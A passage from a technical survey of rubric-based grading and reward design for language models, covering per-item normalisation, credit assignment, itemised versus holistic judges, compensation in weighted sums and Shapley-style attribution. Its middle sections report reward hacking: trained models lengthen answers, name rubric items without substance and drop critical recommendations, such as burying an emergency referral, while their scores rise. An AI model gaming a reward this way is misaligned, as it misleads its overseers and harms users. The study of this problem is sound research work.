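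After 1,300 training steps on creative writing, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons on FictionBench, a story-writing benchmark judged by GPT-5.2. The baseline, which scored answers against the whole rubric at once, won 57.5%. Three human annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. The method also raised HealthBench scores by 14.60%, compared with 8.26% for the baseline.

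These results support the complete method more than the $1/K^2$ argument, because the method changes several things at once. On FictionBench, pairwise comparisons won 69.6% without the gradual introduction of items, while gradual introduction with ordinary scores won only 55.7%. Most of the gain in fiction therefore seems to come from comparing answers instead of scoring them. Removing the extra weight on the newest item lowered the win rate by only 1.8 points. The pattern is reversed on HealthBench, where gradual introduction with ordinary scores produced a gain of 13.40%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that HealthBench's items are easier to verify, so comparisons add less there.

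### Normalising each item before adding

Even with a recorded verdict for every item, the usual training method adds up the verdicts before it calculates advantages. Several papers from 2026 reverse this order. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) first consider two answers with two yes/no rewards. The answers' totals could be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. Ordinary GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in all three cases, although the signal should be stronger when one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither.

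Leaving out the division by the standard deviation fixes this example, but answers with equal totals still get equal advantages. Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately within the group and then add the results. With rubric weights, the advantage becomes

$$A_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, \frac{c_{ij} - \bar{c}_j}{\text{std}(c_j)}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the verdict on item $j$ for answer $i$ and $\bar{c}_j$ is the share of the group that satisfies the item. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch. Before that step, the four fever replies would get +0.40, −0.40, +5.60 and −5.60. Replies A and B no longer have the same advantage. B comes out behind because it lacks the warning signs, which the other three replies include, and failing an item costs more when most of the group passes it.

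Normalising each reward separately does not always separate answers with equal totals. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two of three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. The two sets of normalised values are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero for every answer. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting advantages as non-zero, which is true only of each reward taken alone. *BalCapRL* (2026), which applies the method to image captions, claims only that equal totals need not lead to equal advantages.

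Normalising each item separately also changes the weights. In a group of eight answers, an item that seven pass counts about one and a half times as much, per unit of nominal weight, as an item that four pass. A rubric's author may not want that, and a single wrong verdict on an item that every other answer passed would have a large effect.

The benefit is clearer when rewards have different scales. In Liu and colleagues' test of tool use, a correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and a format reward was 0 or 1. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that the reward with the largest scale can dominate a shared standard deviation. When one reward tends to rise as the other falls, the total may barely vary, and dividing by its small standard deviation magnifies noise.

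Liu and colleagues' method outperformed ordinary GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains models for both accuracy and speed, reports that separate normalisation left far fewer pairs of answers with nearly identical advantages. Both papers combined only a few rewards, so it is uncertain how well the method would work with dozens of items scored by a judge. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that the method still combines the rewards before updating the model, so conflicting preferences can interfere with each other.

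Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply a related idea to rubrics for questions about images. Some of their items have graded scores, such as the similarity between a transcription and the correct text. Transcriptions with one mistake and with ten can both score above 0.9, so the item hardly affects the ranking. The method therefore stretches each item's scores within the group of answers before adding them. If every answer is above a passing threshold, the scores are spread between 0.5 and 1. If every answer is below it, they are spread between 0 and 0.5, and if the group has answers on both sides, between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.98 would become 0.50, 0.79 and 1. These limits prevent the best answer in a uniformly bad group from earning full credit.

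Stretching has no effect on plain yes/no verdicts, which are already 0 or 1, so it would leave fever replies A and B tied. Yu and colleagues' full system beat training on final answers alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. But the system also used programs to check some items, and it withheld the reward when an answer failed an essential item, so that passing easier items couldn't make up for the failure. The gains can't be attributed to stretching alone.

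### Recorded verdicts that training does not use

If the judge records its verdict on each item, an auditor can look up why replies A and B each scored 0.60, but the training algorithm, GRPO, still receives only the two equal scores. *Rubric-Grounded RL* makes the same distinction. Its rubric locates a failure in the measurement, but the algorithm still updates the model on a single number. The method of Motwani and colleagues also updates on a single number, because it adds up its item rewards first.

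Zhu and colleagues show what the addition removes. Without the division by the standard deviation, an answer's advantage is exactly the sum of one credit per item:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{w_j\,(c_{ij} - \bar{c}_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} w_l}$$

The table gives these credits for the four fever replies, in points out of 15.

| Item | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | +1.25 | −3.75 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
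| Correct dose | −2.00 | +2.00 | +2.00 | −2.00 |
| Same active ingredient | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 | −2.25 |
| Taking the temperature | −0.50 | +1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Plain language | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | +3.00 | −3.00 |

Reply D lists the warning signs and earns credit for them, but its total is negative, so ordinary training makes the whole reply less likely, including that list. Zhu and colleagues found that 54.6% of medical answers and 50.4% of science answers had at least one item whose credit had the opposite sign to the answer's advantage. At least one mismatch is likely when a rubric has many items, but the advantage still gave the wrong training signal for some item in about half of the answers.

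The training method CoCA tries to assign each credit to the words that earned it. For the two items with the largest credits, it adds the item's text to the prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change at each token of the answer. Tokens where the predictions change more get a larger share of that item's credit. Training with CoCA raised the average score on seven medical and scientific benchmarks from 55.3% to 64.5%, while ordinary rubric training raised it to 60.3%. On the medical test questions, CoCA fixed 46.3% of failed items and caused 8.6% of passed items to fail.

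This improvement depended on where in the answer the credits were placed. Spreading each credit evenly over the answer gives every token the same total as ordinary rubric training does. When Zhu and colleagues assigned the credits to randomly shuffled positions, the average fell to 53.1%, below the untrained model's. The method also needs a verdict on every item for every answer in the group, so it cannot work with a judge that returns only an overall rating.

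## Item verdicts or one overall score: accuracy, cost and side effects

Item verdicts make it easier to repair an answer, contest a grade or train a model, but they don't necessarily make the grade more accurate. A judge can decide every item correctly and still reach a total that an expert would dispute. Deciding items one by one also usually takes more compute than giving a single rating, and training a model on the sum of the items teaches it to write whatever earns points most easily.

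### Where a single rubric prompt did better

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, compared five ways of having a language model grade open-ended answers that experts had already graded. In the simplest, "single rubric", the judge receives one rubric and gives a grade. "Criteria decomposition" breaks the rubric into smaller criteria, and "list-of-items" presents it as a list. The other two refine the rubric or optimise the prompt automatically.

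Five models judged argumentative essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to get harmful output from a chatbot. The single rubric reduced the average gap between the judge's grade and the expert's by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges, which used neither this rubric nor criteria decomposition. Criteria decomposition consistently did worse than the simpler methods. The list of items had no consistent advantage, though Dev and colleagues suggest trying it with small models or long lists of criteria.

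A decomposed grade can be wrong because the judge gets an item wrong or because the rule that combines the verdicts weighs them differently than experts would. An expert may forgive a weak conclusion in an essay with an excellent argument, but a fixed formula deducts the same points every time. A single rubric prompt leaves that trade-off to the judge. This difference may explain part of RAND's result, but the study compared final grades, so it doesn't show whether the decomposed judge's errors came from the item verdicts or from the way they were combined.

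### Breaking down the answer or the reference

Many fact-checking systems split an answer into individual claims and check each one, whereas a rubric lists what the answer should contain. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared both approaches with a judge that listed neither claims nor requirements.

Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and classified the candidate as fully, partially or not supported by the reference. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. One version of the judge listed the candidate's claims and looked for each in the reference. Another listed the reference's claims and looked for each in the candidate, which is similar to checking rubric items. A third made both lists. The holistic version used a rubric covering correctness and completeness,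 without listing claims. Every version used a single call.

The differences were largest on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers. Half of the candidates copied the reference exactly, and the rest contained only the first half of its answers. The table shows the share each judge classified correctly.

| What the judge listed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
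|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Nothing (holistic) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Claims in the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Listing the candidate's claims worked badly because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, compared with 87% when it listed the reference's claims. Listing the reference's claims used 28% to 29% more tokens than the holistic method. Listing both used 71% to 74% more and was less accurate than listing the reference's claims alone.

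The reference list offered less benefit on two other datasets. On QAMPARI, where the answers are lists, the holistic judges already classified over 99% of cases correctly. Listing the reference's claims barely changed accuracy but used 63% to 69% more tokens. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, listing the candidate's claims was at least as accurate as the holistic method for all four judges that Zhang tested, and the advantage was statistically significant for two. Checking claims one by one may help a judge notice a contradiction, even if it doesn't help with omissions.

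These results favour itemising when the grade is meant to measure completeness. But the test suited the reference list unusually well, because Zhang had made the incomplete answers by removing half of the reference's content. When Zhang labelled 60 cases by hand with a looser standard, listing the candidate's claims did slightly better than the holistic method for every judge. In a separate test with answers written by a language model, the judge that listed the reference's claims marked most of the supposedly complete answers as incomplete.

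The judge also gave the final classification itself, with no formula to combine the claims. The required output format put the classification before the lists, so the lists may partly justify a decision the judge had already made.

### Experts who grade by item and experts who grade overall

The clearest evidence for itemising comes from law. In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) developed DeCE, a judge that calculates two scores from separate lists. They tested it on 224 legal questions. Attorneys wrote the model answers, which separate required information from merely helpful information.

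For the first score, recall, a language model turns the required information into yes/no criteria and checks whether the answer meets each one. For the second, precision, it extracts the statements in the answer and checks whether the attorney's answer supports them. The study then combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number that gives more weight to recall:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

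In an example about medical malpractice in Minnesota, the attorney's answer supports 4 of the 6 statements (precision 0.67), and the response meets 3 of the 4 criteria (recall 0.75). The resulting $F_2$ is 0.73.

Legal experts reviewed 100 answers for the same two qualities, and the researchers calculated an $F_2$ from their decisions. DeCE's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the experts' scores. A judge that used the same language model but gave a single rating from 0 to 4 reached only 0.35. The experts had also given an overall rating to each of GPT-4o's 224 answers, and on those ratings the order was reversed:

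| What the experts provided | Correlation with DeCE | Correlation with the single-rating judge |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall, combined as $F_2$ | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| One overall rating | 0.46 | 0.59 |

Each judge agreed better with experts who had graded the same way it did, so DeCE's 0.78 doesn't show that itemising is better in general. The format doesn't fully explain DeCE's result either, because other judges that reported precision and recall did much worse on the experts' $F_2$. GPTScore reached 0.48 and RAGChecker, which also compares individual claims, reached 0.38. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to DeCE's use of criteria written for each question. Experts who reviewed all 979 generated criteria changed 12% of them, rejected 7 and added 20.

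DeCE also showed a strength of a smaller model that the single ratings did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the top rating for 71.3% of its answers, and the smaller model, which was trained on legal texts, for only 17.0%. The smaller model still had the higher median precision, about 0.50 compared with 0.42. Its answers omitted more of the required points, but a larger share of their statements had support. The precision scores are probably too low for all the models, because an attorney's answer can't list every valid authority and DeCE marks a correct but unlisted case as unsupported.

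### Training on verdicts or on one rating

Using a judge's scores as a training reward also tests the judge, because the model being trained will exploit weaknesses in the reward. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with both explicit and implicit aggregation. They also trained versions with ratings from a judge that had no rubric.

Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall, with relative gains over rubric-free ratings of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The rubric was therefore useful even when the judge returned only one number. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret and control but potentially brittle, and they leave the choice to developers.

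Their comparison tested more than aggregation, because the explicit method used the researchers' category weights while the implicit judge weighed the items itself. GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers in both training and evaluation, which could favour whichever method better fitted that model's scoring tendencies.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers stronger evidence, because it keeps the wording of the items fixed and uses a different judge for evaluation. It trains Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and scores their medical answers in two ways. "Coverage" is the HealthBench score on items written for each conversation, which resemble the rubrics used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote about whether an answer suits the user, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly. A language model applies both sets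 of criteria. The results for the smaller model, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same items, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Same items, in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. When judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers, one judge in 66% of comparisons and another in 94%.

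Appropriateness fell by 10.7 points less with one overall rating than with item verdicts, and coverage was higher. This supports Gunjal and colleagues' preference for implicit aggregation, at least in medicine. The advantage also appeared with the 8-billion-parameter model and in general dialogue, but in science, overall ratings reduced the loss of appropriateness by at most 3.2 points.

Training on the sum also made answers about four times as long. In response to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy items, so a raw HealthBench score can rise just because a model writes more. A weighted sum adds points for every additional item satisfied, whereas extra material may eventually stop raising an overall rating.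 Explicit aggregation can therefore do better on raw scores but worse once scores are adjusted for length.

Shorter answers alone did not solve the problem. Halving the maximum answer length made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1, and the models still earned their points from the wrong items.

### How easy items make up for a critical one

With a weighted sum, an answer can fail a critical item and make up the lost points on easier ones, which is called compensation. Suppose a reply about the child's fever leaves out the warning signs but satisfies the other four items. It earns 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 of 15 points, or 0.67. A short reply that gives only the warning signs and the correct dose earns 5 + 4 = 9 points, or 0.60. The first reply scores higher even though it could leave a parent unaware of an emergency.

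In training, this affects which skills are worth learning. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model's answer satisfies item $i$. With a weighted sum of positive items, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ by a small amount adds $w_i/\sum_i w_i$ times that amount, whatever happens on the other items. The warning signs item has five times the weight of the plain language item, but if plain language is ten times easier to improve, the model gains more from working on it first.

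*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring the effect on the reward. Mentioning an item by name, without any analysis, raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a meaning-preserving paraphrase shifted it. A model could therefore raise its reward by dropping its most important recommendation and naming another item.

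The remedy is to group related items and apply the all-must-pass rule within each group, so that a group earns credit only if the answer satisfies every item in it. An item that describes a fault is satisfied when the answer avoids the fault. A group's weight is the sum of its items' weights, and the score is the passing groups' share of the total weight.

In the fever rubric, the warning signs and the dose could form one group worth 9 points, with the other three items in a second group worth 6. The reply without warning signs now scores 6/15, or 0.40, while the short reply keeps its 0.60. If items pass independently of one another, the gain from improving item $i$ in group $k$ becomes

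$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

where $W_k$ is the weight of the group. The product is the probability that the answer satisfies the rest of the group. If the model gives the correct dose 90% of the time, the gain from improving the warning signs is 9/15 × 0.9 = 0.54 per unit of probability, compared with 0.33 under the ordinary sum. If it gives the correct dose only 20% of the time, the gain falls to 0.12. Grouping thus rewards a model for completing a group that it has nearly mastered, but gives little credit for isolated successes.

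Grouping essential items with trivial ones can make the score less fair than the original sum. In this example, a reply that satisfies two items in the second group but uses difficult language loses all 6 points, even though plain language is worth only 1.

ProRubric, the study's proposed method, uses a language model to sort each rubric's items into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In a medical emergency, the stages could be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. The model rewrites each group as a single description and adds a "failure clause", which is a condition that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. In the editing test, recommending a needless high-risk procedure raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's by 5.8.

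Training with ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum. Grouping the items without rewriting them raised it by 8.9 points, so most of the gain came from the change in aggregation. Rewriting was important in science, though, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points and grouping unchanged items recovered at most 3.2.

A strict pass/fail rule was not essential. A version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group scored 36.3 on appropriateness, nearly the same as the standard version's 36.8. Putting all items in one group scored 36.9, but in about two-thirds of the sets of answers sampled for training, every answer then received the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. In all of these versions, no item earns points on its own.

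ProRubric reduced compensation but didn't remove it, because it still sums the groups' scores, so a model can make up for failing one group by doing well on an easier one. The trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, and its appropriateness score stayed far below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model scored well partly because its cautious answers left out most of what the rubrics asked for.

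The harm from compensation also varies by task. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage, the ordinary sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1.

### Changing the weights

The available evidence suggests that giving critical items more weight adds little once a judge decides the items separately. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness was 25.3 with the reweighted medical rubric and 26.0 with the original sum, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

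Gunjal and colleagues tested importance labels by training a model without them. It scored 38.8% on a HealthBench subset, compared with 37.2% for a model trained with the full rubrics. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%, so the choice of items affected the score more than the labels did. The aggregation method used in this test is unclear, so the test only indirectly supports the result on weighted sums.

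The fever rubric shows why moderate changes to the weights may have little effect. The other four items are worth 10 points, so the warning-signs item would need a weight above 10, more than half of the total, to guarantee that they couldn't outweigh it. If two items were equally critical, no set of weights could guarantee this for both, because each would need more than half.

The training experiments show only that ordinary adjustments did little to change what a model learned. Weights can still decide how finished answers rank.

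### Which design suits which use

A single rubric prompt is a sensible default when the goal is one grade that matches experts' overall ratings. It did best in RAND's tests, and in the legal study a single rating agreed with the experts' overall ratings better than DeCE did. A developer should still compare it with an itemised judge on some expert-graded answers, because neither study covers every kind of task.

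Item verdicts are better than one overall score for finding missing content or explaining why an answer lost points. The items should describe what a good answer to that particular question contains. A list of the candidate answer's own claims is better for finding false statements.

The number of judge calls depends on whether the items are judged separately or together. With 16 answers per prompt and an average of 7.5 items, as in the training runs in Gunjal and colleagues, one call per item would take 120 calls for each prompt, while one overall rating per answer takes 16. Asking for all the verdicts on an answer in one call also takes 16, but the outputs are longer and a halo effect may make the verdicts less independent.

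For training, a plain sum is riskiest when a few decisions matter much more than the rest. With all-must-pass groups, as in ProRubric, the judge returns one verdict per group, so the record shows which groups failed but not which item caused each failure. A developer could instead have the judge record a verdict for every item and let a program apply the all-must-pass rule. Such a system might behave differently from ProRubric, whose judge reads each group as a single description.

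A hybrid method can keep the benefits of an overall rating and still provide item verdicts. The judge first reads the whole rubric and returns the rating that determines the grade or reward. A second call then records a verdict on every item, which doubles the number of calls for each of Gunjal and colleagues' prompts from 16 to 32. To save money, a developer could request verdicts for only a random sample of answers, plus any that a user contests.

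Item verdicts and a separate overall score are most useful together when they disagree. If a reply about a fever satisfies items worth 10 of 15 points but receives an overall rating of 2 out of 10, a reviewer has reason to check whether the reply missed an emergency or has a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. The verdicts wouldn't explain the low rating, however, because the judge didn't use them to produce it.

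## Computing each item's share from recorded verdicts

If a fixed formula turned recorded verdicts into the overall score, an analyst can calculate exactly how many points each item contributed. The analyst needs the verdicts, the applied weights, and any rules for penalties, limits and items that don't apply.

The applied weights can change from task to task, or even from answer to answer. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets built by AI agents, fixes a weight for each category of its 129 items and divides it among the items that apply to the task. If a category worth 12% had three equally important items, each would carry 4%, but on a task where one of them didn't apply, the other two would carry 6% each. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to raise the weights of "must avoid" items for each response, depending partly on how much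 damage the response did. The record therefore has to include the weights applied to each answer.

### Three baselines for a weighted sum

The fever reply passed the items worth 5, 3 and 1 points, so their shares are 5/15, 3/15 and 1/15, which add up to its score of 0.60. The two failed items have shares of zero. This calculation compares the reply with one that passes nothing. An analyst can also compare it with a perfect reply or with the average reply to the same question. Zhu and colleagues' credits use the comparison with the average, in which each item contributes $w_j(s_j - \bar{s}_j)$ points, where $s_j$ is the reply's score on the item and $\bar{s}_j$ is the mean score on that item across all the replies. The table uses invented pass rates and gives the contributions in points out of 15.

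| Item | Verdict | Compared with nothing | Compared with full marks | Pass rate | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | yes | +5 | 0 | 80% | +1.0 |
| Correct dose | no | 0 | −4 | 50% | −2.0 |
| Same active ingredient | yes | +3 | 0 | 40% | +1.8 |
| Taking the temperature | no | 0 | −2 | 30% | −0.6 |
| Plain language | yes | +1 | 0 | 90% | +0.1 |
| Total | | 9 | −6 | | +0.3 |

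The first baseline shows where the reply's 9 points came from, the second shows where it lost 6, and the third shows why it scored slightly above the average of 8.7. Listing the warning signs earned the most points, but most replies did that too. The warning about combining products did more to raise this reply above the average.

The comparison with the average depends on which answers the analyst includes. If each prompt has its own rubric, the analyst can only average other answers to the same prompt.

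The choice of baseline matters more when a rubric includes faults. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, has rubric authors weight each item from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical merit. Another rubric could word the same requirement as "recommends aspirin" with weight −5 or "does not recommend aspirin" with weight +5. Measured from zero, a reply that doesn't recommend aspirin gets no points with the first wording and 5 with the second. If 10% of replies recommend aspirin, that reply scores 0.5 points above the average with either wording. The average is therefore a better baseline for comparing shares across rubrics that word faults differently.

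An analyst should also add up the shares of items that describe the same thing. *Not All Criteria Matter* gives an example in which an answer about longer opening hours beats a more informative one because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping items. The three shares look small separately but not when added together.

### Leave-one-out effects

Leaving an item out and recalculating the score measures the item's contribution if the score is a plain weighted sum and the total weight in the denominator stays the same. For example, setting the warning signs verdict to zero lowers the fever reply's score from 9/15 to 4/15, so that item contributed 5/15.

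Deleting the item together with its weight lowers the score to 4/10, a drop of only 0.20, while deleting the failed dose item raises the score to 9/11. The five changes measured this way add up to about 0.02 instead of 0.60. They measure the effect of each deletion, but they don't divide the score among the items.

Item shares may not add up to the overall score when the formula limits the total. Suppose a reply warns against combining products (+3), uses plain language (+1) and recommends aspirin (−5). Its shares add up to −1, but Rao and Callison-Burch's formula raises the score to 0. Penalties alone don't cause this problem, because negative shares add up like any others.

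| Item | Points before clipping | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same active ingredient | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Plain language | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Recommends aspirin | −5 | −4 | −2.0 |
| Total | −1 | −4 | 0 |

Leaving out either merit has no effect because the total stays below zero. Leaving out the aspirin raises the score to 4. The effects add up to −4, although the reply's score is 0.

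An upper limit does the same to good replies. A reply that passes all five items and earns a 3-point bonus would score 18, but a limit of 15 reduces that by 3. Leaving out the warning signs would lower the final score by 2 points, and leaving out the dose would lower it by 1. Leaving out any other item, including the bonus, would not change the score. The effects add up to 3 points for a reply that scored 15.

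The last column of the table solves this problem with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's gains among its members. To compute it, we add the items to an empty rubric in every possible order and record how much the clipped score changes when each item is added. An item's Shapley value is its average change across all the orders. The ingredient warning adds 3 points in the three orders where it comes before the aspirin item and nothing in the other three, so its value is 1.5.

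The items' Shapley values always add up to the overall score minus the score of an empty rubric. With a plain weighted sum, an item changes the score by the same amount whatever order the items are added in, so its Shapley value is its arithmetic share. Other formulas may require a calculation over every subset of the items. A computer can handle the roughly one million subsets of 20 items, but much longer rubrics need an approximation or a shortcut.

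### Nominal and effective weight

Shares describe one answer. An analyst who wants to know which items decide the ranking of many answers needs effective weights, which depend on how much the answers differ on each item. If a proportion $p_j$ of answers pass a yes/no item with weight $w_j$, the variance of the points it awards is

$$w_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)$$

If the items are independent, a 5-point item that 98% of answers pass contributes 25 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.49 to the variance of the overall score, and a 2-point item that half of them pass contributes 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.00. The 2-point item therefore contributes about twice as much and has more effect on how the answers rank.

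The heavier item still takes 5 points from each of the 2% of answers that fail it, which may be what its author wanted. On a harder set of questions where only 60% of answers pass, it would contribute 6.00, far more than the other item. An effective weight depends on both the rubric and the set of answers, so it should not be reported as a property of the rubric alone.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats nominal weights as claims about importance that one can test against an expert panel's judgement. One of its measures is the largest fraction of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core item and passing everything else. This shows how much the rubric lets other items compensate for a failed core item, and computing it requires no graded answers. If experts consider the warning signs and the dose core items, the figure for the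 fever rubric is 11/15, or 73%.

Effective weights are harder to define when items tend to pass or fail together. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that a component's unique contribution to the variance of a total is unambiguous only if the components are uncorrelated. One common solution, which Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, applies to tests with two types of question, is to divide each covariance equally between the two components:

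$$e_j = \frac{w_j^2\sigma_j^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j \sigma_{ij}}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the scores on item $j$, $\sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of items $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the weighted total. These effective weights add up to 1.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) uses a different measure, the "main effect", which is the share of the total's variance that one variable accounts for by itself. To compare the two measures, suppose that half of the answers pass each of the earlier items, "gives the correct dose" (weight 4) and "names a source" (weight 1).

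| Measure | Correct dose | Names a source |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 80% | 20% |
| Effective weight, uncorrelated items | 94% | 6% |
| Effective weight, correlation of 0.6 | 84% | 16% |
| Main effect, correlation of 0.6 | 97% | 53% |

The source item has a main effect of 53% because answers that name a source usually also give the correct dose. Adding a source to an answer would raise its formula score by only 1 point out of 5. Main effects overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%, as they do here. If the items were uncorrelated, both measures would give 94% and 6%.

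Paruolo and colleagues examined six composite indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They found that a variable's declared importance often differed greatly from its main effect. Because of correlations in the data, there was often no set of non-negative weights that could achieve the declared importance. Rubric authors with strongly correlated items may face the same obstacle.

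Some of the variance may also be noise. In Brennan's constructed example, four free-response questions make up 40% of a test's score range. They account for 42% of the variance from real differences between test takers, but 68% of the error variance that affects comparisons between them. Similarly, a rubric item with inconsistent verdicts could have a large effective weight mostly because it moves scores up and down at random.

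### Items with continuous scores

If a judge's item scores are based on probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts, multiplying each score by its weight still gives the item's exact share, but that share can be misleading. If answers that fail an item typically score 0.4 and answers that satisfy it 0.6, even a failing answer typically earns 40% of the item's weight. Subtracting the item's average score removes these automatic points.

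It doesn't correct for the small gap between 0.4 and 0.6. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* calls this gap the item's reward gain and writes the score on item $k$ as

$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $Y_k$ is 1 if the answer truly satisfies the item and 0 otherwise, $a_k$ is the judge's average score for answers that don't satisfy it, $\Delta_k$ is the gain, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the remaining error. Satisfying an item with weight $w_k$ therefore adds $w_k \Delta_k$ to the weighted total on average, instead of $w_k$.

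Unequal gains can reverse a ranking. Suppose three equally weighted items have gains of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. An answer that satisfies only the first item gets 0.8/3 from its gains, while one that satisfies the other two gets only 0.4/3. The study splits the difference between two answers' scores into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = B_{ij} + G_{ij} + E_{ij}$$

$B_{ij}$ is the difference that would remain if all items had the average gain, $G_{ij}$ is the effect of the unequal gains, and $E_{ij}$ contains the errors. For the answer with two satisfied items, $B_{ij}$ is +0.13 and $G_{ij}$ is −0.27, so that answer would lose by 0.13 without errors.

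The test used Mistral-7B as the judge and PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every item. The judge's scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favoured the answer that satisfied more items, and 86.44% when they favoured the other answer.

Rescaling every item to the same gain made the rankings worse. The share of answer groups that the scores ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%, even though the researchers calculated the gains from the correct labels. Rescaling also divides an item's errors by its gain, so an error of 0.05 becomes 0.25 on an item with a gain of 0.2, but only about 0.06 on an item with a gain of 0.8.

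The study's own method limits extreme scores instead. It sorts all item scores for a group of answers into a low and a high cluster, then clips scores that lie beyond the clusters' medians. This raised the share of perfectly ranked groups to 77.22%. The improvement is modest: across two judges and two datasets, the method corrected 74 of the 6,054 pairs with unequal gains and reversed 35 that had been right. Clipping happens before the scores are added, so the items' shares still add up to the total, which is useful to an auditor.

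Nominal weights also did not reliably improve rankings. PointRubric gives "hard" requirements a weight of 3 and "soft" ones a weight of 1. In one test, the researchers treated the official ranking based on these weights as correct. Applying the same weights to the judge's scores produced fewer perfectly ranked groups than equal weights in four of ten settings and made no difference in two. Even the right weights can fail to produce the intended ranking if the gap between the judge's scores for good and bad answers is larger on some items than on others.

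### Dividing a failure under all-must-pass

Leave-one-out effects are little help under the all-must-pass rule. If the fever reply fails on both the dose and the temperature, leaving out either item doesn't change the overall score, so both effects are zero. The Shapley value divides the failure between them, and *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that it has a simple formula.

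Let $F$ be the set of items that the answer failed. For any smaller rubric $S$ made from the same items, let $v(S)$ be 1 if $S$ contains at least one item from $F$, so that the answer fails, and 0 if it doesn't. Now add the items one at a time in random order. An item that the answer passed never changes the result, so its value is 0. A failed item changes the result only if it arrives before all the other failed items. Each failed item is equally likely to arrive first, so

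$$\phi_j = \begin{cases} 1/|F| & \text{if the answer failed item } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

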